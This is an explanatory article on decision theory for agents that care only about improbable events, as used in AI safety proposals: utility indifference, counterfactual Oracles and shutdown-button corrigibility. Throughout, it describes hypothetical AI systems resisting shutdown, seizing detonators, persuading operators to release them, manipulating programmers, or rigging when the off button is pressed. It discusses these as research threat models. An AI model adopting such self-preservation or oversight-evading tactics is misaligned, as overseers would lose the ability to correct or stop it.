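# How agents should decide when their utility depends only on near-impossible events

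## Agents that care only about improbable worlds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose between acts when it is unsure what will follow from them. In most decisions, the outcomes that matter are fairly likely. But for some agents, called rare-event agents here, the choice of act affects utility only if a very improbable event, the trigger event, occurs. In worlds without that event, called ordinary worlds, all their acts have the same utility. AI safety researchers have proposed building such agents on purpose. A voter who cares only about breaking a tie is close to being a rare-event agent, though not by design.

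A rare-event agent can be almost sure that its choice won't matter to it, but it still has to choose. Standard theory gives a definite answer in many cases but none in others.

### Expected utility and its scale

Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act will lead to each one. The rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility, or any of those tied for highest.

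The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility maximization with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

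If the utilities change to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep their order, but the advice reverses, because taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, not just their order. The overall scale doesn't matter. If someone multiplies every utility by the same positive number *x* and adds the same number *y* to each, every act's expected utility goes from *EU* to *x* · *EU* + *y*, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the acts keep the same ranking. Arbital's *Utility function* gives an ice cream example in which doubling all the utilities, multiplying them by 12 or adding 5 to each leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

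The multiplier can also be tiny. If the walker's original utilities are multiplied by one billionth, the comparison is between 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. Taking the umbrella is still the better choice, and the case for it is just as strong, because there is no outside standard by which 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> is a small amount of utility. Much of the reasoning about rare-event agents depends on this fact.

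Conditional probability supplies another part of it. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If 6 days in 10 are rainy and 3 in 10 are both rainy and windy, the probability of wind given rain is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. It would still be one half if only 6 days in 10 billion were rainy and 3 in 10 billion were both rainy and windy. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be an ordinary size. The formula used here, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), requires P(B) to be greater than zero. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) objects to treating it as the definition of conditional probability, partly because it gives no value when P(B) is zero, even where the conditional probability seems perfectly clear.

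The statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle is an axiom of rational choice that lets an agent comparing two acts ignore every state of the world in which both have the same outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the underlying intuition that an agent should be able to evaluate each possible outcome independently of the others. For most agents the principle rules out only a few irrelevant cases, but a rare-event agent's acts are equally good in all the ordinary worlds, so it needs to consider only the worlds where the trigger event occurs.

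### Why anyone would build one

This line of work in AI safety started with *Utility indifference*, a short technical report by Stuart Armstrong (2010). The report describes an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands. As a precaution, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the slightest hint that it is turning against humanity. But an AI with its own goals has a reason to deal with the precaution first. It can seize the explosives, the detonator or the human, and Armstrong expects this to be only a slight extra difficulty for a very intelligent machine.

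If the AI were instead indifferent to whether the explosives went off, and otherwise unchanged, it might still defect. But capturing the detonator would add steps that could go wrong and gain it nothing, so it would most likely defect with the detonator still in human hands.

Armstrong's method for producing this indifference uses a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement. The designers wire the event to the explosives so that it will set them off with very high probability. They then adjust the AI's utility function so that, on average, worlds where the event sets off the explosives are worth exactly as much as worlds with the same history where it does not. This requires much less knowledge than the more obvious method of giving destruction the same utility as successful defection. Armstrong rejects that method because the designers would need to know what utility the AI attaches to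 defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set that utility to zero or minus infinity.

The AI therefore plans as though the detonator will fail, though it believes nothing false. In the LessWrong discussion *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher*, Armstrong explains that the AI knows it may be blown up, and that the detonator is "effectively just an inert lump" from its point of view. The trigger event here is the detonator's failure, not the explosion. The AI's choices beforehand depend only on what would happen in the worlds where the detonator fails, which are improbable because it nearly always works. Strictly, Armstrong's adjustment copies value from those worlds to the rest instead of giving the rest a flat score, but the AI makes the same choices either way.

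The same discussion raises some problems with the design. An AI that is indifferent to the explosives no longer behaves well for fear of them, so Armstrong proposes adding a second batch to which it is not indifferent. Another commenter points out that an AI that plans as if the explosives will fail might take charge of an unstable nuclear reactor, and then nobody would dare press the button. Armstrong agrees, and calls the scheme "nothing like a complete solution". He expects it to have subtler uses, such as making a question-answering AI indifferent to the consequences of its answers.

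Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, develop a design along those lines. An Oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. That still leaves it a way to do harm, because a capable enough Oracle could word its answers so as to persuade its readers to release it. In their "counterfactual Oracle", there is a small probability that the answer goes to an automated system instead of to people. They call this an erasure. The system waits to see what really happens and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the operators shut the Oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is

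R′ = I<sub>E</sub> · R,

where R is the score for accuracy and I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. This is a rare-event agent in the full sense, with the erasure as its trigger event. Persuading a reader earns it nothing, since it gets no reward in any world where there is a reader.

People benefit from such an Oracle because, in the common case, they read the answer it gives for the rare one. How well this works depends on how similar the two cases are. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was erased, the company's profit took a fixed value. When people read the prediction, it became partly self-fulfilling. Profit was then 70% of the fixed value plus 60% of the prediction, so a company due to make 6, with a prediction of 6, made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when predictions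 were erased but not when they were read, because it was predicting profits in a world where nobody had read its forecast.

The problem behind both designs, how to get an agent to let people shut it down, is still being studied. Rational agents have a default incentive to resist shutdown, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) analyses utility functions meant to make them shut down safely when someone presses a button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems which suggest that an agent can meet conditions that look harmless and still, in many cases, try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when it has to give something up to do so. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable it is that they will run for a longer or shorter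 time. These agents don't care only about rare events, but the proposal resembles Armstrong's in that it aims to remove one particular probability from the agent's reckoning.

### The relay

Detonators and Oracles bring a good many complications with them, so a barer case is useful. The following example is made up for illustration. An electrical relay fails with probability 10<sup>-9</sup>, one in a billion. Before finding out whether it has failed, an agent must pull lever A or lever B, and neither lever has any effect on the relay. The agent's utilities are these:

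| | Relay works | Relay fails through wear | Relay fails through tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lever B | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The trigger event is the relay's failure. Suppose first that wear causes every failure, so we can ignore the last column. Lever A then has an expected utility of 10<sup>-9</sup> × 10 = 10<sup>-8</sup>, and lever B has 10<sup>-9</sup> × 4 = 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, so the agent should pull A.

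Both figures are tiny and differ by only 6 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, but the agent should pull lever A as firmly as if the relay were certain to fail. The probability of failure multiplies both scores equally, as a change of scale would, so dividing it out leaves 10 for A and 4 for B. Lever A is therefore two and a half times as good as lever B at any failure probability above zero, even one in a trillion trillion. If the probability is exactly zero, A has no advantage.

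### Why this is not Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is probably the most familiar philosophical problem about tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill so many people that the number could not be written out with all the atoms in the known universe. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that multiplied the two would let such threats override everything else.

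*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with specific numbers. The mugger wants Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, or 1 unit of utility. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. Because Pascal values every additional happy day equally, his expected gain is 100 units against a loss of 1, so he hands over the wallet.

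Pascal could lose his wallet in the likely worlds, but a huge payoff in an unlikely one outweighs that loss. The relay agent's largest payoff is only 20, but it has nothing to lose in the ordinary worlds. The size of the probability can therefore change Pascal's decision but not the agent's. If the mugger were a thousand times less credible, Pascal's expected gain would drop to 0.1 units, less than the wallet is worth, and he should walk away. The relay agent should pull the same lever even if the relay were a thousand times more reliable.

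The usual defences against the mugger also work differently here. One is to cap utility, so that no promise can be large enough to make up for its improbability. Any cap above 20 would leave the relay agent's choice unchanged. Another, which Yudkowsky considers, is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Pascal would then keep his wallet, but the relay agent would lose its only reason to prefer one lever to the other. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs prevail causes trouble very generally, whether or not one accepts expected utility theory. Their paradox requires enormous payoffs, however, which a rare-event agent need not face.

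### Three ways to fail

A rare-event agent can instead fail in three ways. It is *degenerate* if all its acts tie, as both levers would if the agent treated the relay's failure as impossible. It is *paralysed* if its decision rule selects no act, or always falls back on a default. It is *erratic* if its choice flips with changes in probability too small for it to estimate.

The last column of the relay table shows how easily an agent could become erratic. Suppose the total probability of failure stays at one in a billion and one failure in ten is tampering. Given a failure, lever A is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and lever B is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6, so the agent should still pull A. If half of all failures are tampering, A is worth 5 and B is worth 12, so the agent should pull B. The agent's choice therefore changes when the probability of tampering rises from one in 10 billion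 to five in 10 billion.

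## How a payoff limited to a rare event works like a false belief

The relay agent knows that the relay almost certainly works, yet it pulls the lever that would suit a broken relay. Someone who saw only its choices could not tell it from an agent that wrongly believed the relay had failed. Armstrong's designs rely on the fact that an agent's values can make it act as if it held a false belief. A designer can produce this behavior by making utility constant across ordinary worlds, or by copying value into them from the worlds where the trigger event occurs.

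### Flat utility in ordinary worlds

Let X be the trigger event. The agent gets a constant utility *c* if X does not occur and a utility *u*, which depends on its act, if X does. The expected utility of an act is then

P(not X) · *c* + P(X) · E[*u* | X],

where E[*u* | X] is the act's average utility in the worlds where X occurs. If no act can change P(X), the first term is the same for every act, and the second is E[*u* | X] times a positive number that is also the same for every act. The act with the highest total is therefore the act with the highest E[*u* | X]. The constant was 0 in the relay example, but a million would give the same choice.

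Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define the condition on P(X) exactly and call an event that meets it *unriggable*. An event is unriggable if, after any history of observations and actions, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. The mechanism changes a good deal for events the agent can influence, which the next section covers.

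Their Theorem 13 states the match with false belief. Let Z be an unriggable event, and let I<sub>Z</sub> be 1 if Z happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that maximises a reward R while acting as if Z were impossible behaves in the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

R′ = I<sub>Z</sub> · *c* + (1 − I<sub>Z</sub>) · R.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this *effective disbelief*. For the relay agent, Z is the relay working.

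The proof compares the scores that the two agents give to a policy. The agent that disbelieves in Z strikes out every history in which Z happens, then divides the probabilities of the remaining histories by P(not Z) so that they sum to 1 again. Its score for the policy is the average of R over those histories. Call that score V. The accurate agent strikes nothing out. The histories with Z add *c* · P(Z) to its score, and the histories without Z add P(not Z) · V, since they carry the same rewards at their original probabilities. Its total is

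*c* · P(Z) + P(not Z) · V.

No policy can change P(Z) or P(not Z), so the accurate agent's score for each policy is the other agent's score times a positive number, plus a constant. Both agents therefore rank all policies the same way. The same argument applies from any history onwards, so they keep agreeing as observations come in, as long as P(not Z) stays above zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the theorem to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives people wristbands that let them buy alcohol. Half of the attendees are old enough to drink, and judging age by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for ID. A human checks one attendee in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if the human corrects its decision. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.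 Its best plan is to give everybody a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 points per attendee, against about 0.50 for judging by appearance.

If the reward is instead constant whenever no human check takes place, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. When a check is certain, giving a wristband to someone who looks adult gains a point two times in three and loses one otherwise, for an average of 1/3. Refusing averages 0, because the point lost for wrongly refusing an adult is regained at the bar. For someone who looks underage, giving a wristband averages −1/3 and refusing averages 0. The robot therefore works all evening as if a human were checking everyone, though it knows that 99 in 100 people go unchecked.

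### Changing values instead of beliefs

Effective disbelief is an extreme case of a more general trade-off between probability and utility. *Utility vs Probability*, a LessWrong post, considers an agent choosing between two acts. The expected advantage of the first act is P(X) times the utility gap between the acts if X occurs, plus P(not X) times the gap if it does not. Doubling the odds of X doubles the first term relative to the second, and so does doubling the utility gap in the X worlds. A designer can therefore make the agent act on different odds by rescaling its utility, without changing its beliefs. When the multiplier on ordinary worlds goes to zero, utility becomes flat across those worlds.

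A reply to the post puts this in terms of many possible worlds. When an agent chooses between two acts, its behaviour depends only on each world's probability multiplied by the difference in utility between the acts in that world. A change of utility can have the same effect on behaviour as a change of belief, provided that the agent gives some probability to every world the new belief allows and that a technical condition on how acts lead to outcomes holds. A change of belief cannot always reproduce the effect of a change of utility. If the new utility function reverses which act is better in some world, the utility difference there changes sign, and changing the world's probability cannot reproduce this because probabilities are never negative.

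The same confusion can arise with people. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who at first gave funding AI alignment a 0.001% chance of working and valued success at 10 billion lives saved. The expected value was 100,000 lives, and both preferred another charity. Later, both put the expected value at 1 billion lives and switched to alignment, April because she had changed her estimate of the odds and Autumn because she had changed her values. To reach that figure, April would have had to raise her probability to 10%, and Autumn her valuation to 100 trillion lives. Someone who saw only their donations couldn't tell which of them had changed her values.

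If the behaviour is the same, a designer could install the false belief instead. A commenter in *AI indifference through utility manipulation* proposes doing this for the detonator by giving every world in which the explosives go off a prior probability of zero and scaling up the rest. Armstrong agrees that the AI would act in the same way but sees two dangers. A very intelligent AI could work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why, and might decide to repair it. The AI would also soon observe something to which it had given no probability, because the outcome it considers impossible nearly always happens.

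An agent with altered utility and accurate beliefs has no false belief to discover. In *Trapping AIs via utility indifference*, Armstrong (2012) describes an AI that writes the code for a second AI. A chance event nearly always sends the code to a hard drive for people to inspect, and very rarely sends it to a machine that runs it unsupervised. The first AI cares only about the rare case, so it has no reason to disguise anything dangerous in the code. Longer programs are more likely to be erased, which gives it a reason to keep the code short. In Armstrong's view, the trap works "even if the AI knows everything there is to know".

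One commenter there doubts that a capable AI would have a utility function that anyone could edit in this way. A chess program, for example, can't calculate how a move affects its chance of winning, so it pursues substitutes such as material advantage, and its original goal may be only implicit in its strategies. Armstrong replies that designers could build the indifference in early and let the AI derive its strategies from the altered goal. That plan is reasonable for an AI that derives its strategies from an explicit goal. Theorem 13 assumes an agent that maximises expected reward, so effective disbelief may be only approximate in a system that doesn't do so exactly.

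### Copying value into the likely outcome

Armstrong's detonator design of 2010 copies value by an exact formula. Take all the worlds that share a given history up to the chance event that nearly always sets off the explosives. Let E<sub>1</sub> be those in which the likely outcome follows and E<sub>0</sub> those in which the unlikely one does. U(E<sub>1</sub>) and U(E<sub>0</sub>) are the average utilities of the two groups, each worked out as if that group were certain to contain the actual world. Armstrong leaves utility unchanged in E<sub>0</sub>, and in E<sub>1</sub> replaces *u* with

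*v* = *u* − U(E<sub>1</sub>) + U(E<sub>0</sub>).

Subtracting U(E<sub>1</sub>) brings the average utility of the likely worlds to zero, and adding U(E<sub>0</sub>) makes it equal to the average of the unlikely ones. The overall average is then U(E<sub>0</sub>) too, whatever the odds. Before the chance event, the agent therefore ranks its plans by U(E<sub>0</sub>) alone, as it would if the unlikely outcome were certain.

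Armstrong's replies in *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* work this through for an AI that wants only paperclips. It can misbehave openly and make 1,000 paperclips before its operators blow it up, or 1,002 if the explosives fail. It can pretend to behave and make 1,001. Or it can remove the explosives first and then misbehave, at a 50% risk of losing one paperclip, for an average of 1,001.5. Suppose, to complete the example, that the explosives fail one time in a thousand:

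| Plan | Explosives work | Explosives fail | Average of *u* | Average of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehave, leave explosives | 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,000.002 | 1,002 |
| Misbehave, remove explosives | 1,001.5 | 1,001.5 | 1,001.5 | 1,001.5 |
| Pretend to behave | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The unaltered AI removes the explosives. For the altered AI, the explosion is worth 1,000 − 1,000 + 1,002 = 1,002, so it misbehaves with the explosives in place and its operators almost certainly destroy it. It leaves them in place because removing them would mean making half a paperclip fewer. Without that loss, the first two plans would tie at 1,002, and the AI's choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

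The formula compares only worlds with the same history because a single overall correction would fail. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of a coin flip that someone the AI dislikes has bet on. If the correction balanced heads against tails only on average, before anyone bet, the AI would want that person to lose once it knew about the bet.

Matching histories also answers an objection that a commenter raised to *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. An agent that is indifferent to dying buys a lottery ticket and arranges to be killed by explosives if it loses. It then survives only if it wins, the objection goes, so the correction would seem to make death as good as winning. But the agent has already lost the lottery by the time the explosives might go off, whether or not they work, so death after losing is worth only as much as survival after losing. The commenter accepted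 this answer.

Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the chance event do not depend on the odds. E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>0</sub> share a history up to the event, so anything the agent learns beforehand rules out both or neither, and their average utilities stay equal. After the event, an agent that finds itself in E<sub>1</sub> goes back to pursuing *u*, because the utilities of all the worlds in E<sub>1</sub> have shifted by the same amount and the worlds keep their order. An agent with flat utility that became certain it was in an ordinary world would instead be indifferent among all its actions from then on.

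*Indifference utility functions* uses the same correction for an AI whose operators may press a button to change its utility from *u* to a different function. The change has a small probability ε of failing, and this failure is the trigger event. The compensation is the expected value of *u* if someone presses the button and the change fails, minus the expected value of the new utility if it succeeds.

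A more recent design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), doesn't use a chance event. It lets an AI refuse changes to its goal without penalty, then rewards each action with the value that action was predicted to have if the AI did refuse, plus a small bonus for accepting. In a simple grid world, an AI has to cross a tile that may set off a shutdown request, but it can first detour to a button that blocks such requests. The detour takes time and gains the AI nothing, since it could refuse the request without penalty anyway. The AI therefore goes straight to its target, and the bonus makes it accept the request if one comes. As with the paperclips, this depends on a small loss. Hudson notes that the reward doesn't discourage the AI from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so interfering with the update channel should always carry some penalty.

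Hudson criticises Thornley's proposal for treating survival of a shutdown command as guaranteed even when it is very unlikely. Hudson's own agents also choose their route as if no update will take effect, but a separate part of the reward determines whether they accept an update.

### False thermodynamic miracles

Effective disbelief looks strangest when the agent sees an event it has been disregarding happen. Armstrong's "false thermodynamic miracle" is a flat-utility design built around this situation.

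A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas and nearly always arrives intact. With a tiny probability ε, the random motion of the gas molecules replaces it with a random signal. This coincidence is called a "miracle", and the design assumes that the agent can neither cause one nor make one more likely. The agent's utility is the same in all worlds where no miracle happens to this signal.

A second AI is at the other end of the wire. It switches on only if it receives the ON code, a particular string of 100 binary digits, and erases itself if it receives anything else. People send it the ON code.

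Before the signal arrives, the first AI is almost certain that the second will switch on. But it cares only about worlds with a miracle. In those worlds, the wire delivers 100 random digits, which match the ON code with probability 2<sup>-100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup>. The first AI therefore plans as if the second will stay off.

Then the ON code arrives, as the first AI expected. It now cares only about worlds in which the molecules destroyed the ON code and happened to write the same code again. The second AI is on in all of these worlds, so the first plans for the second to be running. The first AI can't tell that no miracle took place, because a miracle that reproduces the ON code looks exactly like no miracle. It therefore still has something to plan for as long as such a coincidence has some probability, although one reader of the proposal supposed that it would stop here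 because it had seen that no miracle took place.

It also knew all along that it would almost certainly reverse course, and one might expect it to prepare for the reversal. The probabilities show why it doesn't:

| What happens in the wire | Probability | Does the agent reverse? | Do its acts affect its utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal gets through | 1 − ε | Yes | No |
| A miracle writes some other code | ε × (1 − 2<sup>-100</sup>) | No | Yes |
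| A miracle writes the ON code | ε × 2<sup>-100</sup> | Yes | Yes |

In nearly all the worlds where the agent reverses, nothing it does affects its utility. Among the worlds where its actions do matter, reversal has a weight of only 2<sup>-100</sup>, since ε cancels. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit by preparing for a silent second AI if that AI stays off, and G units by preparing for an active one if it switches on. The agent prepares for the active one only if G is more than about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Its reversal isn't irrational, because its best policy from the start specifies what to do if ON arrives and what to do if something else does, and it follows that policy throughout.

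*An Oracle standard trick* recommends passing every Oracle's output through such a process by default, unless the design rules it out, so that the Oracle acts as if nobody will read its message. A commenter there points out that the Oracle then predicts a world in which its answers have suddenly stopped. If traders and generals have come to depend on it, it will describe markets and armies in disarray, which doesn't tell its users what they wanted to know. This distortion gets worse the more useful its answers have been.

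An agent that plans for the trigger event also plans for how people would respond to it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives the example of a counterfactual Oracle, which earns a reward only when the system erases its answer unread. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, the first may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. The operators therefore must not ask again after an erasure, even though erasures rarely happen.

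Another objection raised in the discussion of the miracle design was that an agent that cares only about miracle worlds would trade away anything in the other worlds for a slight gain where its utility can vary, and would presumably try to escape if confined. The reply was that the method is for finding out how an AI would act under a false belief, not for confining it, and that an AI that really held the belief would be just as keen to escape. This answers the point about escape but not the one about trading away everything else. If pulling lever A also burned down the building whenever the relay worked, the relay agent would still pull it. Outsiders can exploit the same indifference with bets, which a later section covers.

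### How flat the ordinary worlds must be

So far, we have assumed that utility is exactly constant in ordinary worlds. In a real system, some difference in utility between acts, called *leakage*, is likely to remain in those worlds, perhaps because one act takes more time or electricity.

In the relay example with wear as the only cause of failure, lever A's expected advantage was 6 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. Now suppose lever B is slightly easier to pull, which adds a little utility when the relay works. Because the relay almost always works, the agent should pull B if the added utility is more than about 6 × 10<sup>-9</sup>.

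In general, let *p* be the probability of the trigger event, let D be the advantage of act A over act B if the event occurs, and let L be the leakage in favour of B. The agent chooses A only if

*p* · D > (1 − *p*) · L,

or, for a small *p*, if L is less than roughly *p* · D. With more than two acts, the act that is best in the trigger event has to pass this test against each of its rivals. For a D of 6, the gap between the levers when the relay fails, the limits are these:

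| Trigger event | Probability | Leakage that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A check on one attendee in a hundred | 10<sup>-2</sup> | 0.06 |
| The relay's failure | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| A miracle with ε = 10<sup>-9</sup>, after ON arrives | 8 × 10<sup>-40</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>-39</sup> |

However small a fixed leakage is, there is a probability of the trigger event below which the leakage decides the choice. The last row also shows that the miracle design becomes far more delicate once the signal arrives. The agent's plan for an active second AI tolerates about 10<sup>30</sup> times less leakage than its earlier plan did, because the arrival of ON makes a miracle that much less likely. (Rankings that put the trigger event strictly below ordinary worlds, in the section on lexicographic probability, tolerate no leakage at all.)

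Effort causes leakage in a flat-utility design if it lowers the agent's utility in every world. One commenter in *AI indifference through utility manipulation* says that agents are naturally lazy because acting lowers their utility, and sees this as helpful, because a lazy agent won't interfere with its off switch for no reason. But the same laziness can stop an agent from answering questions. If thinking of a good answer lowers utility by a millionth of a unit in every world, and the answer gains 10 units only in a one-in-a-billion event, the agent does best to give no answer. A sceptic in *An Oracle standard trick* predicts that any agent which cares only about miracles will end up catatonic, but this is wrong if the agent's utility is exactly flat.

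Armstrong's compensation is much less fragile, though this is inferred from the two formulas and is not a published result. Compensation gives the likely worlds the full value of the unlikely ones, so the gap of 6 between the levers appears in both. If the designers miscalculate the correction in favour of lever B, the error has to exceed about 6 to change the choice, whereas a leakage of 6 × 10<sup>-9</sup> was enough before. The penalty for effort also counts at its normal size, which is why a penalty of half a paperclip could keep the AI away from the explosives without stopping it from making paperclips. However, compensation requires someone to work out U(E<sub>0</sub>), the average value of worlds that almost never occur. According to *Utility vs Probability*, that calculation needs the AI's own probability estimates, so designers can't do it from outside by rescaling the utility function.

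## What happens when the agent can influence the event

Effective disbelief requires that the agent cannot change the probability of the trigger event. If it can, flat utility stops working. Suppose the relay agent could wear out the relay with little effort. Pulling lever A gives it an expected utility of 10<sup>-8</sup> if it leaves the relay alone and 10 if it wears the relay out, so it wears the relay out.

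The constant utility of ordinary worlds made no difference before, but it now affects what the agent does. If it is 0, the agent breaks the relay. If it is a million, the agent guards the relay against failure. The agent has no reason to do either only if the constant is exactly 10, the value of the best lever when the relay fails. A designer who wants an agent to be neutral about an event it can influence therefore has to compensate the agent, and adjust the amount as the agent's prospects change.

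### The corrigibility utility function

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) works out such a compensation for an off switch. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The agent's normal utility function, *u*, is the programmers' first attempt to write down their own goals, and they don't fully trust it. A second function, *s*, rewards shutting down. The combined function should make the agent shut down when the programmers press the button, but give it no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. It should also ensure that any machines the agent builds obey the button, and otherwise leave the agent maximising *u*.

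The simplest combination scores the agent by *u* if nobody presses the button and by *s* if somebody does, with a fixed reward for shutting down. If that reward is less than the agent expects from carrying on, it will use resources to keep people away from the button. If the reward is more, the agent will use resources to get the button pressed, and might do harm to alarm the programmers into pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates one of Thornley's theorems, which has a similar conclusion. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed reliably prevents a press, and one with the opposite preference reliably presses the button.

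A fixed reward might strike the balance at the start, but an agent that then won a lottery would have more to lose from a shutdown than it had the day before. Soares and colleagues therefore let the compensation depend on the agent's first act, *a*:

U = *u* if nobody presses the button,

U = *s* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

where *f*(*a*) = E[*u* | not pressed; *a*] − E[*s* | pressed; *a*].

The "; *a*" means the probabilities are those that hold if the agent does *a*. By the time somebody presses the button, *a* is in the past and *f*(*a*) is fixed, so the agent chooses its second act to maximise *s*, and it shuts down.

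To see how the agent chooses its first act, split its expected utility into two cases:

E[U; *a*] = P(not pressed; *a*) · E[*u* | not pressed; *a*] + P(pressed; *a*) · (E[*s* | pressed; *a*] + *f*(*a*)).

When *f*(*a*) is written out, the two terms in *s* cancel, and the last bracket becomes E[*u* | not pressed; *a*]. Both cases now have the same average, and their probabilities sum to 1, so

E[U; *a*] = E[*u* | not pressed; *a*].

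The agent chooses its first act to maximise this quantity. (One informal write-up of the result says the condition is that the shutdown command is given, but its formula conditions on the command *not* being given.) The probability of a press no longer appears in the quantity, so if two acts differ only in how likely they make a press, the agent won't give up anything, however little, to do one instead of the other.

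But *s* has dropped out of the calculation as well. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If that takes the slightest effort, the agent won't do it, however heavily *s* penalises machines that keep running, because *f*(*a*) compensates for the penalty in full. Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, since the method depends on that compensation.

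### The infinite improbability drive

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's score, but the agent still averages only over worlds where the button is not pressed. If it can decide when the button gets pressed, it can control which worlds are included in that average.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches has an expected utility of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[*u* | not pressed; *a*] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down half the time.

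Longer odds don't put it off. Suppose one lottery ticket in 10 million wins, and the agent considers buying a ticket and building a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. By the formula for conditional probability,

P(win | not pressed; *a*) = P(win and not pressed; *a*) / P(not pressed; *a*) = 10<sup>-7</sup> / 10<sup>-7</sup> = 1.

The agent evaluates the plan as if it were certain to win, and would give up almost anything worth less than the prize to carry it out. But 9,999,999 times in 10 million, the ticket loses and a shutdown follows. AI safety researchers call this an *infinite improbability drive*, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

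Such an agent doesn't have to start out as a rare-event agent. If only worlds where the button isn't pressed count, and people seldom press it, the agent's choices are about ordinary life. By building the device, the agent reduces the share of worlds that count to one in 10 million.

The agent acts as if a commitment to press the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. This mistake is odder than a false belief that the button will stay up, because someone with only that belief would expect the arm to jam, not the coin to land heads. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as an irrational policy of "managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but leave the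 details to future work.

The incentive also works in reverse. If an arm is already set to press the button when the coin lands heads, the agent has a reason to remove it. If the programmers would shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. If the agent can't reach the button, it can commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button then.

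### The gambling arm in a simulated factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, put the arm into a toy simulation of a car factory. The AI running the factory gets 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once people press a button, it loses 2 for each petrol car but still gets 1 for each electric car. The factory makes 10 cars per time step, and people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The AI predicts the simulated world perfectly, so the simulation tests the formulas, not the behaviour of any trained system.

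In the third step, the AI can build the arm at no cost and gamble. It makes 20 cars if it wins, but if it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Holtman compared three designs: an AI with no compensation, one with the 2015 formula adapted to many time steps, and one with Holtman's own formula.

| Probability of winning | No compensation | 2015 formula | Holtman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
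| 0.3 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 0.4 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Doesn't gamble |
| 0.5 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Doesn't gamble | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

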